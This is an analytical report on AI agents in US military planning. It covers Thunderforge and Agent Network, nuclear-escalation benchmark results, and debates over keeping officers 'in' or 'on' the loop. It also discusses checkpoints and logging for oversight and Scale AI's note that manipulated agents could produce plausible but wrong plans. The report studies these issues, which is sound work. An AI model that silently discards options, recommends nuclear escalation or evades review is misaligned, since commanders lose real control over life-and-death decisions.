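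How the choices were presented also affected the results. When a threat of force was added as a third option, Gemini mostly chose that middle option. With three options, the smaller of two Llama models chose force at a 26 percent higher rate than the larger one. All of these models are old, but the comparison is relevant to a headquarters that has to fall back on a small local model, because the switch could change its simulated enemy's behavior or its own recommendations in the middle of a crisis.

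Scale announced the second benchmark on December 3, 2026. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of a fixed set of actions in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. They varied the country and added sentences that raised the pressure, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and newer versions had replaced several of them by December.

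In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. The country being advised affected the rate more than added pressure did. Models chose a nuclear option in 31 percent of responses when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike raised the rate by at most about 8 percentage points. The higher figure for North Korea isn't necessarily a bias, since countries have different nuclear policies.

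The most worrying result for a planning staff is the models' inconsistency. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 percent of the prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officers could ask the same question and get very different advice. Some of the variation comes from the test, which used a setting that lets a model choose less likely answers. A stricter setting would make the answers more uniform but hide how close the decision had been.

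Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, giving the same answer in all five runs to 72 percent of them, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

The benchmark gives the clearest evidence of how replacing a model could change the advice. 27 of the 28 pairs of models differed significantly in escalation. No pair differed significantly on whether to build nuclear weapons, because nearly every answer was no. A staff that switched models might therefore see no change in one kind of advice and a large change in another. Payne had made a related point, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), that the effects of AI on strategic decisions could depend on which systems governments deploy.

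The two benchmarks also show why a result from one test shouldn't be assumed to hold in another. In 2025 the models tested were readier to recommend force to the United States than to China or Russia. In 2026 the models tested chose nuclear options least often for the United States. The questions and models differed, so the results don't contradict each other, but neither reliably shows how AI in general would advise an American commander.

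Neither study has a human comparison group, so it is not known whether five experienced officers would agree on more than 43 percent of the prompts. The format is also far from staff work, because a model answers one multiple-choice question and cannot ask for more intelligence or consult an ally. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of the escalation prompts, models chose it 19 percent of the time, usually to combine options or attach conditions. The tests covered only the models themselves. Jensen and colleagues write that anyone deploying a system with its own instructions, documents and tools should test it separately, which would apply to Thunderforge. They released the scenarios, prompts and answers from the 2026 study so that others can check the work.

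### Can testing earn confidence?

Scale AI argues that a commander should approve an important course of action only with "justifiable confidence" in the system that produced it, and that careful testing can provide this confidence. It calls for tests of the data, the models, the interactions between agents, and the people and software that monitor them. These tests would cover what an agent can do and what it might actually do, including under attack.

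Its best example comes from 2020, when the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tested software that spots intruders on security cameras. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but did badly at dawn and dusk. Because testing had shown when people could rely on the software, the center wrote instructions that let bases halve the number of guards by day and by night but called for full staffing at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather.

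Scale AI admits that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature and that most benchmarks test models in the abstract instead of as teams of agents in the field. This seems to conflict with its claim, later in the same paper, that its testing "ensures" that its multi-agent systems reliably meet operational requirements. The company's December announcement, *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), was more careful. It recommended repeating runs, shuffling options and varying countries, but said these practices alone would not show that a model was ready to inform national security decisions. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* also calls for routine testing before governments deploy such models.

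Critics doubt that anyone has the right thing to measure. The guards' software had a known answer every night, because testers could send a person to the fence and see whether an alarm went off. Nobody has fought a nuclear war between states, so League and Dawson point out that there is no record against which to judge a model's choices in one. Repeating the test doesn't help much. They compare it to weighing a steak a hundred times while the butcher's thumb rests on the scale, which gives a very precise wrong answer. Researchers could compare models with solved problems in game theory, historical crises or human players, but League and Dawson do not think that any of these would fully settle the matter. (They propose a large research program in which their own laboratory would take part.)

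The objection is weaker for other parts of a plan. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026), a review of military systems, mainly argues that criticism of one kind of AI often doesn't apply to another. Calculating fuel needs and finding deep-water ports have right and wrong answers, so Thunderforge's testers could measure an agent's errors on them much as the Joint AI Center measured missed intruders. But to check an agent's predictions of whether an enemy fleet will turn back, they would have only a few past wars, which differ in most of the ways that matter.

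A staff could test how much a recommendation depends on the model by playing the same air and sea options against enemies run by three different models. If the air option wins against only one of them, the commander should know that before choosing it. Winning against all three would be somewhat reassuring, though the models may have been trained on many of the same books about war.

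## How much of the machine's work people should review

In its 2024 request, DIU asked for software whose output planners could review, change and refine. When Scale AI won the contract in March 2025, it promised human oversight but didn't define the term. By January 2026, the company had defined it in a way that left people less to review. It argued that commanders and staffs should move from being "in the loop", where they approve every action, to being "on the loop", where they set goals, supervise the agents and choose among the courses of action the agents present.

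In the destroyer example, an officer in the loop would approve the coordinator's list of questions, where the ship meets its tanker, and each change to the simulation before it runs. An officer on the loop would see the finished comparison of tested options and pick one. The commander approves the final plan either way, so the dispute is over how much of the earlier work an officer should review.

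### The case for staying on the loop

Scale's agents are supposed to adjust a plan and rerun the simulation repeatedly. If an officer took one minute to approve each of 1,000 runs, the approvals would take almost 17 hours, and nobody would read the later requests carefully. Officers have limited attention, so they should probably give more of it to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

Commanders already review their staff's work selectively. A commander states an intent, reads the result and asks about the parts that look weak, but doesn't approve every phone call the logistics section makes about a port. Scale AI wants agents to take over the first pass, proposing what a development means and how to respond, while people "set intent, apply judgment, and own the risk".

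Scale also points to the Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx defenses already in use. Once a crew switches them on, these systems can detect, classify and engage an incoming missile faster than any chain of command could respond. Scale expects more military systems to work like this as attacks get faster. It quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, who said a human brain cannot keep up with a swarm of 1,000 drones.

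Missile defense is a poor guide to planning. A Phalanx gun must fire within seconds, while a theater plan can take up to two years, according to Scale AI. A week of review would be about 1 percent of that time. Speed is a much stronger argument for limiting review in a crisis, when the enemy's first move has made the plan obsolete and the staff has hours to change it.

Scale proposes to vary agents' autonomy by mission, with more where time is short, the limits are tight or the effects are mostly reversible. It expects people to keep direct control over the targeting of individuals, fighting in cities and strategic moves that could escalate a war, even if this is slower. By that standard, people should choose any campaign plan against a nuclear-armed country. Agents could search for deep-water ports with little supervision, because a wrong answer does no harm until someone acts on it. Many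 planning steps fall between these cases, such as dropping an option from the list, and Scale acknowledges that someone still has to draw the line between human and agent control there.

### When communications fail

Scale goes further for systems that an enemy has cut off from their operators. It says these will have to work "off the loop", following rules and guidance that people wrote in advance. A drone that needs permission to continue could only stop or go home when it lost contact, so an enemy could defeat it with a jammer. A commander accepts something similar when a submarine goes out of radio contact and its captain has to act on earlier orders.

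Rules written in advance cover only what someone foresaw. For example, a drone that has lost contact can't receive news that the two sides have signed a ceasefire.

Most of this argument doesn't apply to planning software. When a headquarters loses its satellite links, its officers are still in the building and can approve the work of agents running on local machines. The headquarters may lose access to its best language model and will lose fresh data, which are reasons to check the output more carefully. Full autonomy would become an issue if agents sent orders directly to units, but in the public descriptions of Thunderforge, agents present options to people.

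### Automation bias

In *Losing the Loop*, a two-part essay from National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2026) argue that people question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, and may in time give its reasoning as much weight as their own analysis, or more. Annett and Giordano call these effects measurable but give no measurements, so they predict what will happen to staffs without evidence of how often it does.

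The way language models write may make this worse. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) point out in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the models' articulate recommendations, with precise coordinates and ranked targets, can lead operators to defer too much. The Army War College officer who defended Donovan's flawed plan is one example.

In its list of ways to attack agents, Scale AI acknowledges that a manipulated agent could produce plausible but wrong courses of action that people approve under time pressure. It wants officers to learn to question and attack the agents' outputs, and to know where the agents stop being reliable. It also wants software that blocks some actions until a person approves them.

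A hypothetical example shows whether automation bias would outweigh the benefit of a better tool. Suppose a mediocre tool gets 30 of 100 options wrong and a wary officer catches 27 of the errors, so three bad options get through. A better tool gets only three wrong, about the rate of the best software in the September 2025 DASH experiment, but the officer has come to trust it and catches only one. Two bad options get through, so the staff is slightly better off with the better tool, even though the officer has become complacent.

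But if the staff then moves to an unfamiliar problem, or an enemy corrupts the database, the better tool could also start getting 30 options wrong. An officer who still catches only a third of them would miss 20. The danger is therefore greatest when staff use a reliable system in conditions that nobody tested, which could easily happen at the start of a war.

People can also trust a system too little. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators will bypass a model if nobody has worked out how it fails. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy requires the department to adopt leading new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to find out how they fail. Kane and Chaudhry cite the HalluLens benchmark, on which models gave false answers to about 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions. Those results are from 2025, and newer models and agents that look facts up should do better,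 so the figures aren't an estimate of Thunderforge's error rate. The wide range suggests, though, that a staff needs to know how its own model performs on its own tasks.

### Losing the skill to plan

Planners learn to judge a course of action partly by writing their own and having colleagues criticize it. If agents write the first version, officers get less practice at the work they are supposed to check. Annett and Giordano describe this as cognitive offloading, in which people hand over the thinking along with the task and engage less deeply. They say passive monitoring is not enough once a system carries out tasks by itself, and want training to develop what they call cognitive discipline as well as technical skill.

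The loss of planning skills would matter most when the software fails and experts have to take over, as Jensen and Strohmeyer expect them to. An officer who has spent a whole posting supervising agents might find it hard to build a deployment schedule by hand, especially with half the usual staff.

Scale AI replies that officers will need different skills, such as assigning work to agents, supervising them and understanding data. It also wants systems that degrade gracefully, so that people can still command when the agents are under attack or seem unreliable. This is a good design goal, but it assumes that people have kept up the skills to command without the agents.

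There is little evidence on whether AI agents help or harm planners' own skills. The favorable report from the Command and General Staff College wargame doesn't show how well the novices could plan afterward without the AI. A better test would train two groups, one with agents and one without, and then have both plan without agents. Scale has proposed comparing staffs with and without agents. If officers took turns in each group, these comparisons could provide similar evidence and would also keep officers in practice.

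### Options the commander never sees

A commander can keep full authority over a decision and still have little real choice. Annett and Giordano argue that software that ranks, frames and narrows information partly determines the decision before anyone deliberates. If agents generate 300 courses of action and show the commander three, they have already rejected the other 297. They may have rejected some because the ships would run out of fuel, and others because their scoring gave too little weight to an ally's goodwill.

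Human staffs also filter options. A planning team may discuss a dozen ideas and brief the commander on only two or three, sometimes out of habit or because one person argued most forcefully. But a logistics officer who disagreed with the choice can say so at the briefing, and the commander can ask what else the team considered.

The software may start filtering information before there are any options. *From Reliability to Fit*, an Army War College article, describes planning systems that join formerly separate data sources and use AI to give a staff one continuous picture of operations. This should spare officers a lot of searching, but if the software leaves something out of that picture, every staff section may miss it.

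Scale AI's approach is to keep decisions traceable and let commanders set the objectives and limits in advance. It describes logging every message, decision and change of state among the agents during simulation runs in its tests. Such a log would help an investigator find out why the agents dropped an option, but a busy commander is unlikely to read it.

A staff could also read a random sample of the rejected options. If one in ten rejected options was good, a sample of ten would have about a 65 percent chance of including at least one good option, and a sample of 30 about a 96 percent chance. At five minutes an option, the smaller sample would take 50 minutes to read and the larger one two and a half hours. Finding a good option would be a reason to recheck how the software scores them.

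Annett and Giordano propose a more formal remedy. They sort AI systems into five levels of autonomy, from assistive tools that gather data to systems that direct themselves in complex environments. Thunderforge, as Scale describes it, would mostly fit their "advisory" level, where AI ranks options and shapes courses of action. When its agents change variables and start new simulation runs on their own, it would come closer to "supervisory autonomy", where software carries out limited tasks and adjusts them within set bounds. At that level, Annett and Giordano want fixed points for intervention and enforced reviews. They would also require a person's approval for any decision that crosses a defined threshold of escalation.

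In the destroyer example, the most useful checkpoint would come at the start, when an officer reading the coordinator's list of questions could notice in a few minutes that no agent was going to check the missile launchers. Another good one would come just before the software discards options. This approach is fairly close to Scale's idea of grading autonomy by mission, since Annett and Giordano would also allow more autonomy when time is short. But Scale emphasizes that frequent approvals are a bottleneck, while Annett and Giordano emphasize that friction forced people to pause and reflect, and they think AI is removing it.

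They also warn that if the same data systems inform a plan and measure its effects, the measurements can appear to confirm errors in the data. For example, if a database wrongly lists an enemy fuel depot as destroyed, agents would plan around the depot's absence and then count the strike as a success. Thunderforge's planned uses include assessing whether a command's actions are working, so its users would need evidence from outside the system, such as a new photograph of the depot.

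### Fifty minutes of checking

Review time also affects how to read the claims about speed. In the July 2025 DASH experiment, software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to write three. Neither figure includes checking. At an assumed five minutes per option, an officer would need 50 minutes to check all ten machine options, about three times as long as people took to write theirs.

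Someone should check the human options too, so a fair comparison adds 15 minutes to the people's time.

| Who writes, and what the staff checks | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write three options; staff check all three | 16 min | 15 min | 31 min |
| Software writes ten; staff check all ten | 8 sec | 50 min | 50 min |
| Software writes ten; staff check the top three | 8 sec | 15 min | 15 min |
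| Software writes ten; staff check until they find three sound ones, if 70% are sound | 8 sec | about 21 min | about 21 min |

The software still saves time if the staff checks only some of its options, but the gain is far smaller than the headline figures. Counting both writing and checking, an option takes a little over ten minutes when people write it and five when the software does, so a 400-fold advantage in writing speed becomes twofold overall. Even instantaneous software would save almost no more time, because nearly all the remaining time is spent checking.

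The result depends on the assumption that each check takes five minutes. If a check takes 30 seconds, the software is about 11 times faster per option. If it takes 20 minutes, the software is only about a quarter faster. Five officers could split ten options and finish checking them in ten minutes, but this would still use 50 minutes of staff time.

Better options help more than faster writing. Suppose the September 2025 times, about 19 minutes for people and under a minute for the best software, were for one option each. With a five-minute check, people would need 24 minutes per option and the software about six, a fourfold difference. But only 48 percent of people's options were sound, against 97 percent of the software's, so people would have to write and check about two to get a sound one. The software would therefore be about eight times faster per sound option. This assumes the officer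 checking the options can tell a good plan from a bad one, which is far from certain if people under the same stress write bad plans about half the time.

Theater plans take much longer to check. If a team needed two working days to examine one option, ten options would take four working weeks. That could still be much faster than a two-year process, but it is far from "machine speed". The most useful measure for a command would be the time from the commander's request to a plan the staff is willing to sign.

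### How small a staff can be

If software does more of the work, a headquarters could have fewer people. In July 2025, Jensen and Strohmeyer argued for replacing the Napoleonic staff, partly because a large central staff is vulnerable to the cyberattacks, electronic attacks and long-range strikes that China aims to use to disrupt American decision-making. Across their scenarios, their "adaptive" design, in which people and agents work through constant feedback, scored highest and held up best against such attacks.

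They say the military would have to buy much more computing power and train officers who can audit an algorithm's recommendations. They also warn that separate agents could pull an operation in different directions unless the agents share a command logic.

Richards and Arrington accept part of this case in their October 2026 article for War on the Rocks. They want AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information, while the part that coordinates that information and is accountable for it stays mostly intact. They would start with the running estimate, a staff section's current judgment of its own field, such as how long the fuel will last. Large staffs spend a lot of time updating these estimates, which software can do continuously. A smaller staff could also spread out more easily and would give off fewer signals for an enemy to find.

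Richards and Arrington worry mainly that cuts could remove people the headquarters needs in a fight. Having two officers who know the same job helps when a network link fails or a section chief dies, even if it may look wasteful before then. They therefore want the Pentagon to test different staff designs at one headquarters before going further.

The two proposals agree that experienced people have to supervise the machines. They differ mainly on what keeps a headquarters working under attack. A small staff can move more easily to escape missile strikes, but a larger one is better able to work without software if the network fails. Jensen and Strohmeyer say China would attempt both missile strikes and network attacks. The argument for mobility is also weaker for Thunderforge's first users than for a field headquarters, because Indo-Pacific Command and European Command normally work from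 fixed sites in Hawaii and Stuttgart.

The amount of review needed is a reason to prefer Richards and Arrington's approach. In a hypothetical staff of 100, 60 people gather and summarize information and 40 coordinate and check plans. Halving both groups leaves 20 checkers. If agents also double the number of options, each checker has four times as much to review as before. Halving only the information group leaves a staff of 70, including all 40 checkers, and each has twice as much to review. A command that cut its staff because software had made planning faster could easily lose the time it saved during review.

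### Rules for weapons and rules for planning

The main US rule on human judgment is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive sets up a review process but doesn't require a person to approve every shot. The process covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage" targets, according to the definition quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

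The directive's stated purpose covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Software that drafts a campaign plan is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the directive probably doesn't apply to Thunderforge. Annett and Giordano read it more broadly, as requiring human involvement whenever the military uses AI-based systems in operations, but the purpose statement doesn't support that reading.

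A defense official described the policy broadly in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This is hard to reconcile with a directive that provides for weapons able to choose their own targets. In planning, the promise presumably covers the commander's choice of a plan, but it is unclear whether an agent's decision to discard 297 options counts as critical.

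CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for widening the rules to treat the software kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. This would require a new definition, which is further evidence that the current one is too narrow. Even the wider definition might not cover Thunderforge, because theater planners do most of their work long before anyone tracks a particular target.

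In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the rules.

Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to the defense secretary a week after the order. Gallego (2026) worried that a hurried revision might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he also asked how the new version would protect against harm from targeting recommendations by AI decision support systems. A rule on such recommendations would come much closer to covering planning software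 than the current directive does. Gallego added that if an accident involved allied troops or civilians, the United States could lose access to bases and airspace, which most theater plans depend on.

Trump's memorandum applies to AI throughout the national security agencies, so it covers Thunderforge. It requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed, which is closer to having a person on the loop than in the loop. The memorandum also says commanders remain accountable, but the passage on accountability deals mainly with free speech, privacy and unlawful surveillance, and doesn't cover the quality of military plans.

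Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum didn't make one office responsible for ensuring that AI systems work properly, or direct money to that work. It did order the director of national intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, to submit standard testing methods within 120 days. It also called for a training program on the capabilities and limits of AI, which could help reduce automation bias. But someone still has to carry out the tests and give officers time for the training.

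Scale AI says Thunderforge must comply with the Responsible AI Toolkit from the Pentagon's AI office and with DIU's Responsible AI Guidelines, which include worksheets to complete before release. Scale doesn't mention a minimum amount of human review in these requirements.

Congress has started to write AI rules that cover more than weapons. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard assessment of the AI models the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a legal research group. The act also creates a committee of senior officials to set policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI. The assessment could apply to the models inside a planning tool, but it wouldn't determine how many of the tool's steps a person has to approve.

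In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal year 2027 that spells out what human judgment requires. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene, shut it down and take manual control, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, although this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

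Most of these provisions suit weapons better than planning software. The proposed database of failures, unintended behavior and near misses could still help planners if Congress applied it to their tools. An officer at European Command who caught an agent's error about a harbor's depth could then warn planners in Hawaii.

In mid-October, the draft existed in two versions, one that the full House had passed and another that had cleared only the Senate committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A week later, the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). No final version appears to have become law by early December.

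## 2026: a change of models, a wider agent project and a reported 36 percent gain

### Indo-Pacific Command loses Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic allowed most military uses of Claude but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarizes a later court opinion, gives the dates. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused on February 26. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its tools, and on March 3 Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk. On March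 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2.

The order greatly affected Indo-Pacific Command, which had brought AI into its whole headquarters more than a year earlier and had relied heavily on Claude, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust*. At a conference in Honolulu in early March, Bob Stephenson, who had described the command's AI wargaming plans in 2025, asked the audience what happens "when you concentrate on one [AI] model" and suddenly can't use it. He said he had begun thinking about this in September 2025. The command already had a plan to become "model-neutral", meaning able to work with models from different companies, and Stephenson said, "Now we're just going faster."

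The command had held an AI summit in Hawaii two weeks before, which ended on February 24, the day Hegseth met Amodei. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *USINDOPACOM AI Summit Focuses on Practical Integration* (2026) lists the summit's three main topics as applying AI to warfighting, building resilient infrastructure and getting good data. None was explicitly about depending on one company's model.

The United States was at war with Iran by the time Stephenson spoke. He said that in that war, Central Command was using some AI tools that had worked well for his own headquarters, but he didn't name them.

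Theater planning, such as working out where a destroyer should refuel, doesn't obviously fall under Anthropic's restrictions on spying on Americans and operating autonomous weapons. The staff still lost the model because the dispute was about contract terms for the whole department. A command choosing a model for its planning agents therefore has to consider both how well the model plans and how likely the command is to lose access to it.

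### What it takes to be model-neutral

Stephenson illustrated the command's planning problem with a ship sent to launch a missile, much like the earlier destroyer example. The answers to questions about fuel, reloading and the launcher affect one another, so the command was trying to build agentic workflows that could handle such questions "at scale".

Replacing the model is fairly easy with a chat assistant, because the officer can paste the question into another product and judge the answer. It is harder in an agentic workflow, where the model's output often goes to another agent or a database that is not set up to handle a new style.

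In *The Anatomy of AI Deployment*, published in November 2026, Hisham Mohamed of Scale AI divides a government AI system into eight parts and argues that the model is the smallest. The others are the agency's structured data, the prompts, the software that retrieves documents and keeps a memory, the "scaffolding" that plans steps and retries failures, the tools the model can call, the settings that trade cost against speed and consistency, and the test set. An agency licenses the model but can own or control the rest. Mohamed writes that agencies swap models every few months, so the choice of model is easy to reverse.

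Scale sells the other seven parts, so it has a reason to understate the model's importance. Mohamed is also writing about government work such as permit applications, where a few weeks of worse answers may be tolerable. Still, his list is a good guide to what a command has to redo when it changes models.

Developers would usually start with the prompts. Mohamed says that revising an early prompt step by step typically raises its test-set score from about 70 percent to the high 80s or low 90s with the same model. Some of that improvement comes from clearer instructions, which should help any model, but some probably comes from wording that suits one model and would have to be reworked for another. For instance, when told to "list launcher faults", one model might list every fault and another only the serious ones.

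A small drop in accuracy at each step can make a chain of steps much less reliable. In the earlier ten-step example, a model that got each step right 98 percent of the time had an 82 percent chance of getting all ten right. If its replacement got each step right 95 percent of the time until developers reworked the prompts, that chance would fall to 60 percent.

The tool connections need checking too. To look up a destroyer's missiles, the weapons agent has to send the database a request with the right fields in the right order. A new model might leave out the hull number or give a range in kilometers when the simulation uses nautical miles. Developers can put ordinary software between the models and the tools to reject badly formed requests and make the agent try again. This software will always catch a missing hull number, but it will catch a wrong unit only if the request has to state the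 unit or the number is absurd.

Then someone has to test the whole workflow. Suppose it has eight agents, and officers write 50 problems with agreed answers for each agent. At an hour per problem, that is 400 hours of work, or ten weeks for one officer. A command can then run a new model through all 400 problems five times, with computers doing most of the marking. Most of the work of being model-neutral therefore comes at the start, before any model is withdrawn. If a command starts writing its tests only after a ban, its planners have to wait while the work is done.

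Even then, a staff can't test everything. If each of the eight agents could run on any of three approved models, there would be 3^8, or 6,561, combinations, so the staff would have to settle on a few and stay with them. It would also need tests of qualities that have no single right answer, such as how aggressively a new model plays the enemy, since models differ a great deal in this.

Preparing for lost connections can also make it harder to switch models. Mohamed thinks an agency should usually leave the model as it is and build around it, but he accepts fine-tuning, or further training of the model itself, when the most sensitive work has to run on smaller models on local machines. A headquarters that expects an enemy to cut its connections is in that position. Fine-tuning improves only the model that receives it, so a command that lost the right to use that model would have to repeat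 the training on another.

Officers also have to adjust to a new model. Paul Gaertner, an Australian defense official on Stephenson's panel, said he worried about people trusting AI too little as well as too much, and Stephenson agreed. A change of models could cause both problems, because officers may trust the new model as much as the old one even though its weaknesses are different, or stop using a good replacement after one odd answer.

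### Did Thunderforge use Claude?

No public source says that Thunderforge used Claude. ExecutiveGov (2025), like Scale's own announcement, names Microsoft as the supplier of the language models. Scale later said its agents could draw on a range of models, and these could have included Claude. Defense One's article on the command's reliance on Claude doesn't mention Thunderforge, and Stephenson didn't say whether the agentic workflows he described were part of it.

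If Thunderforge did contain Claude, Scale would have had to replace the model. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court on the risk of Claude being built into the department's systems "by the Department or its contractors". There is no public report that the ban delayed the program or changed how its agents behaved.

### Where the ban stands

Anthropic sued in early March, and two federal courts have since reached different results because the government had acted under more than one law. By April 8, a judge in California had temporarily blocked the government-wide ban, while the D.C. Circuit appeals court in Washington had declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

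In her final ruling on August 27, the California judge, Rita Lin, found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and that the designation before her was unlawful. *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Axios, 2026) reports one of her reasons: the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Her order left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier, as *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains, and didn't give Indo-Pacific Command its model back. A week later Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its contractors (*Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, Washington Examiner, 2026).

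On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the second designation, which rests on a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

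On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would probably agree. As of early December, the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude therefore seems to be in force, but the order to the rest of the government does not.

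The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than its own order allowed. In June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On August 31 it added OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its department-wide AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Nine days after the deadline, officials expected to have all classified work off Anthropic's models by October, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026), from the Spanish news site Qué!, put the withdrawal more than a month after the deadline and noted that nobody had explained the delay.

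The department needed more than seven months to change models, even with an order from the defense secretary. Some of that time may have gone to security approvals and contracts, which a better-designed workflow wouldn't shorten. Indo-Pacific Command hasn't published how long its own change took or what it cost.

### Agent Network

On June 25, 2026, while the Pentagon was still replacing Claude, it launched Agent Network, a larger project with agents. The project is the second of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department's January 2026 AI strategy. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs it with three combatant commands. European Command and the newly renamed U.S. Pacific Command are Thunderforge's first users. The third, Southern Command, covers Central and South America and the Caribbean.

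The agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department says the network doesn't select or strike targets by itself and leaves every decision to commanders. It names Palantir, which built the software behind the Pentagon's Maven AI targeting project, and Lumbra, which makes software that coordinates agents.

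| | Thunderforge | Agent Network |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | March 2025 | June 2026 |
| Run by | Defense Innovation Unit | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office |
| Companies named | Scale AI, Anduril, Microsoft | Palantir, Lumbra |
| Commands named | Indo-Pacific, European | Pacific (the same command, renamed), European, Southern |
| Main stated work | Developing and wargaming campaign plans | Turning intelligence into options, including targets |
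| Promised speed | Hours or days to test a course of action | Seconds to present an option |

Thunderforge and Agent Network differ mainly in the stage of an operation at which staff would use them. Staff would use Thunderforge mostly to plan a campaign, often long beforehand, and Agent Network mostly to notice and respond to changes, which is closer to J3's work than J5's. Agent Network's stated job centers on the live monitoring that Scale described in January as "not yet a capability".

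The two still overlap, because the Pentagon also wants Agent Network to support operational planning, Perez reported. Richards and Arrington, who want smaller headquarters staffs, treat it as an example of AI doing staff work in general.

No public source appears to link the projects. The Department of War doesn't mention Scale or Thunderforge in its release. In its policy paper on wargaming, Scale praises Agent Network as part of the Pentagon's strategy but doesn't claim a role in it. The same staffs in Hawaii and Stuttgart could therefore get agents from two separate teams of companies, and nobody has explained how the agents would share a plan.

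A hypothetical case shows why the agents should be able to read the campaign plan. Suppose the plan leaves an enemy fuel depot alone until day five because the staff wants enemy ships to keep returning to it. On day two, Agent Network finds the depot lightly defended and offers it as a target. A commander who remembers the reason for waiting will decline, but a tired commander or a relief officer might not remember it. If the agents could read the plan, they could show the reason next to the option.

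Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports the launch alongside a theoretical objection by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, the word or part of a word that it reads or writes. Some tasks need more computation than the model can do with the tokens available, and Sikka argued in 2025 that it can't reliably get those right, however well its developers train it. He based this on a computer science theorem that, roughly, some problems can't be solved without more time.

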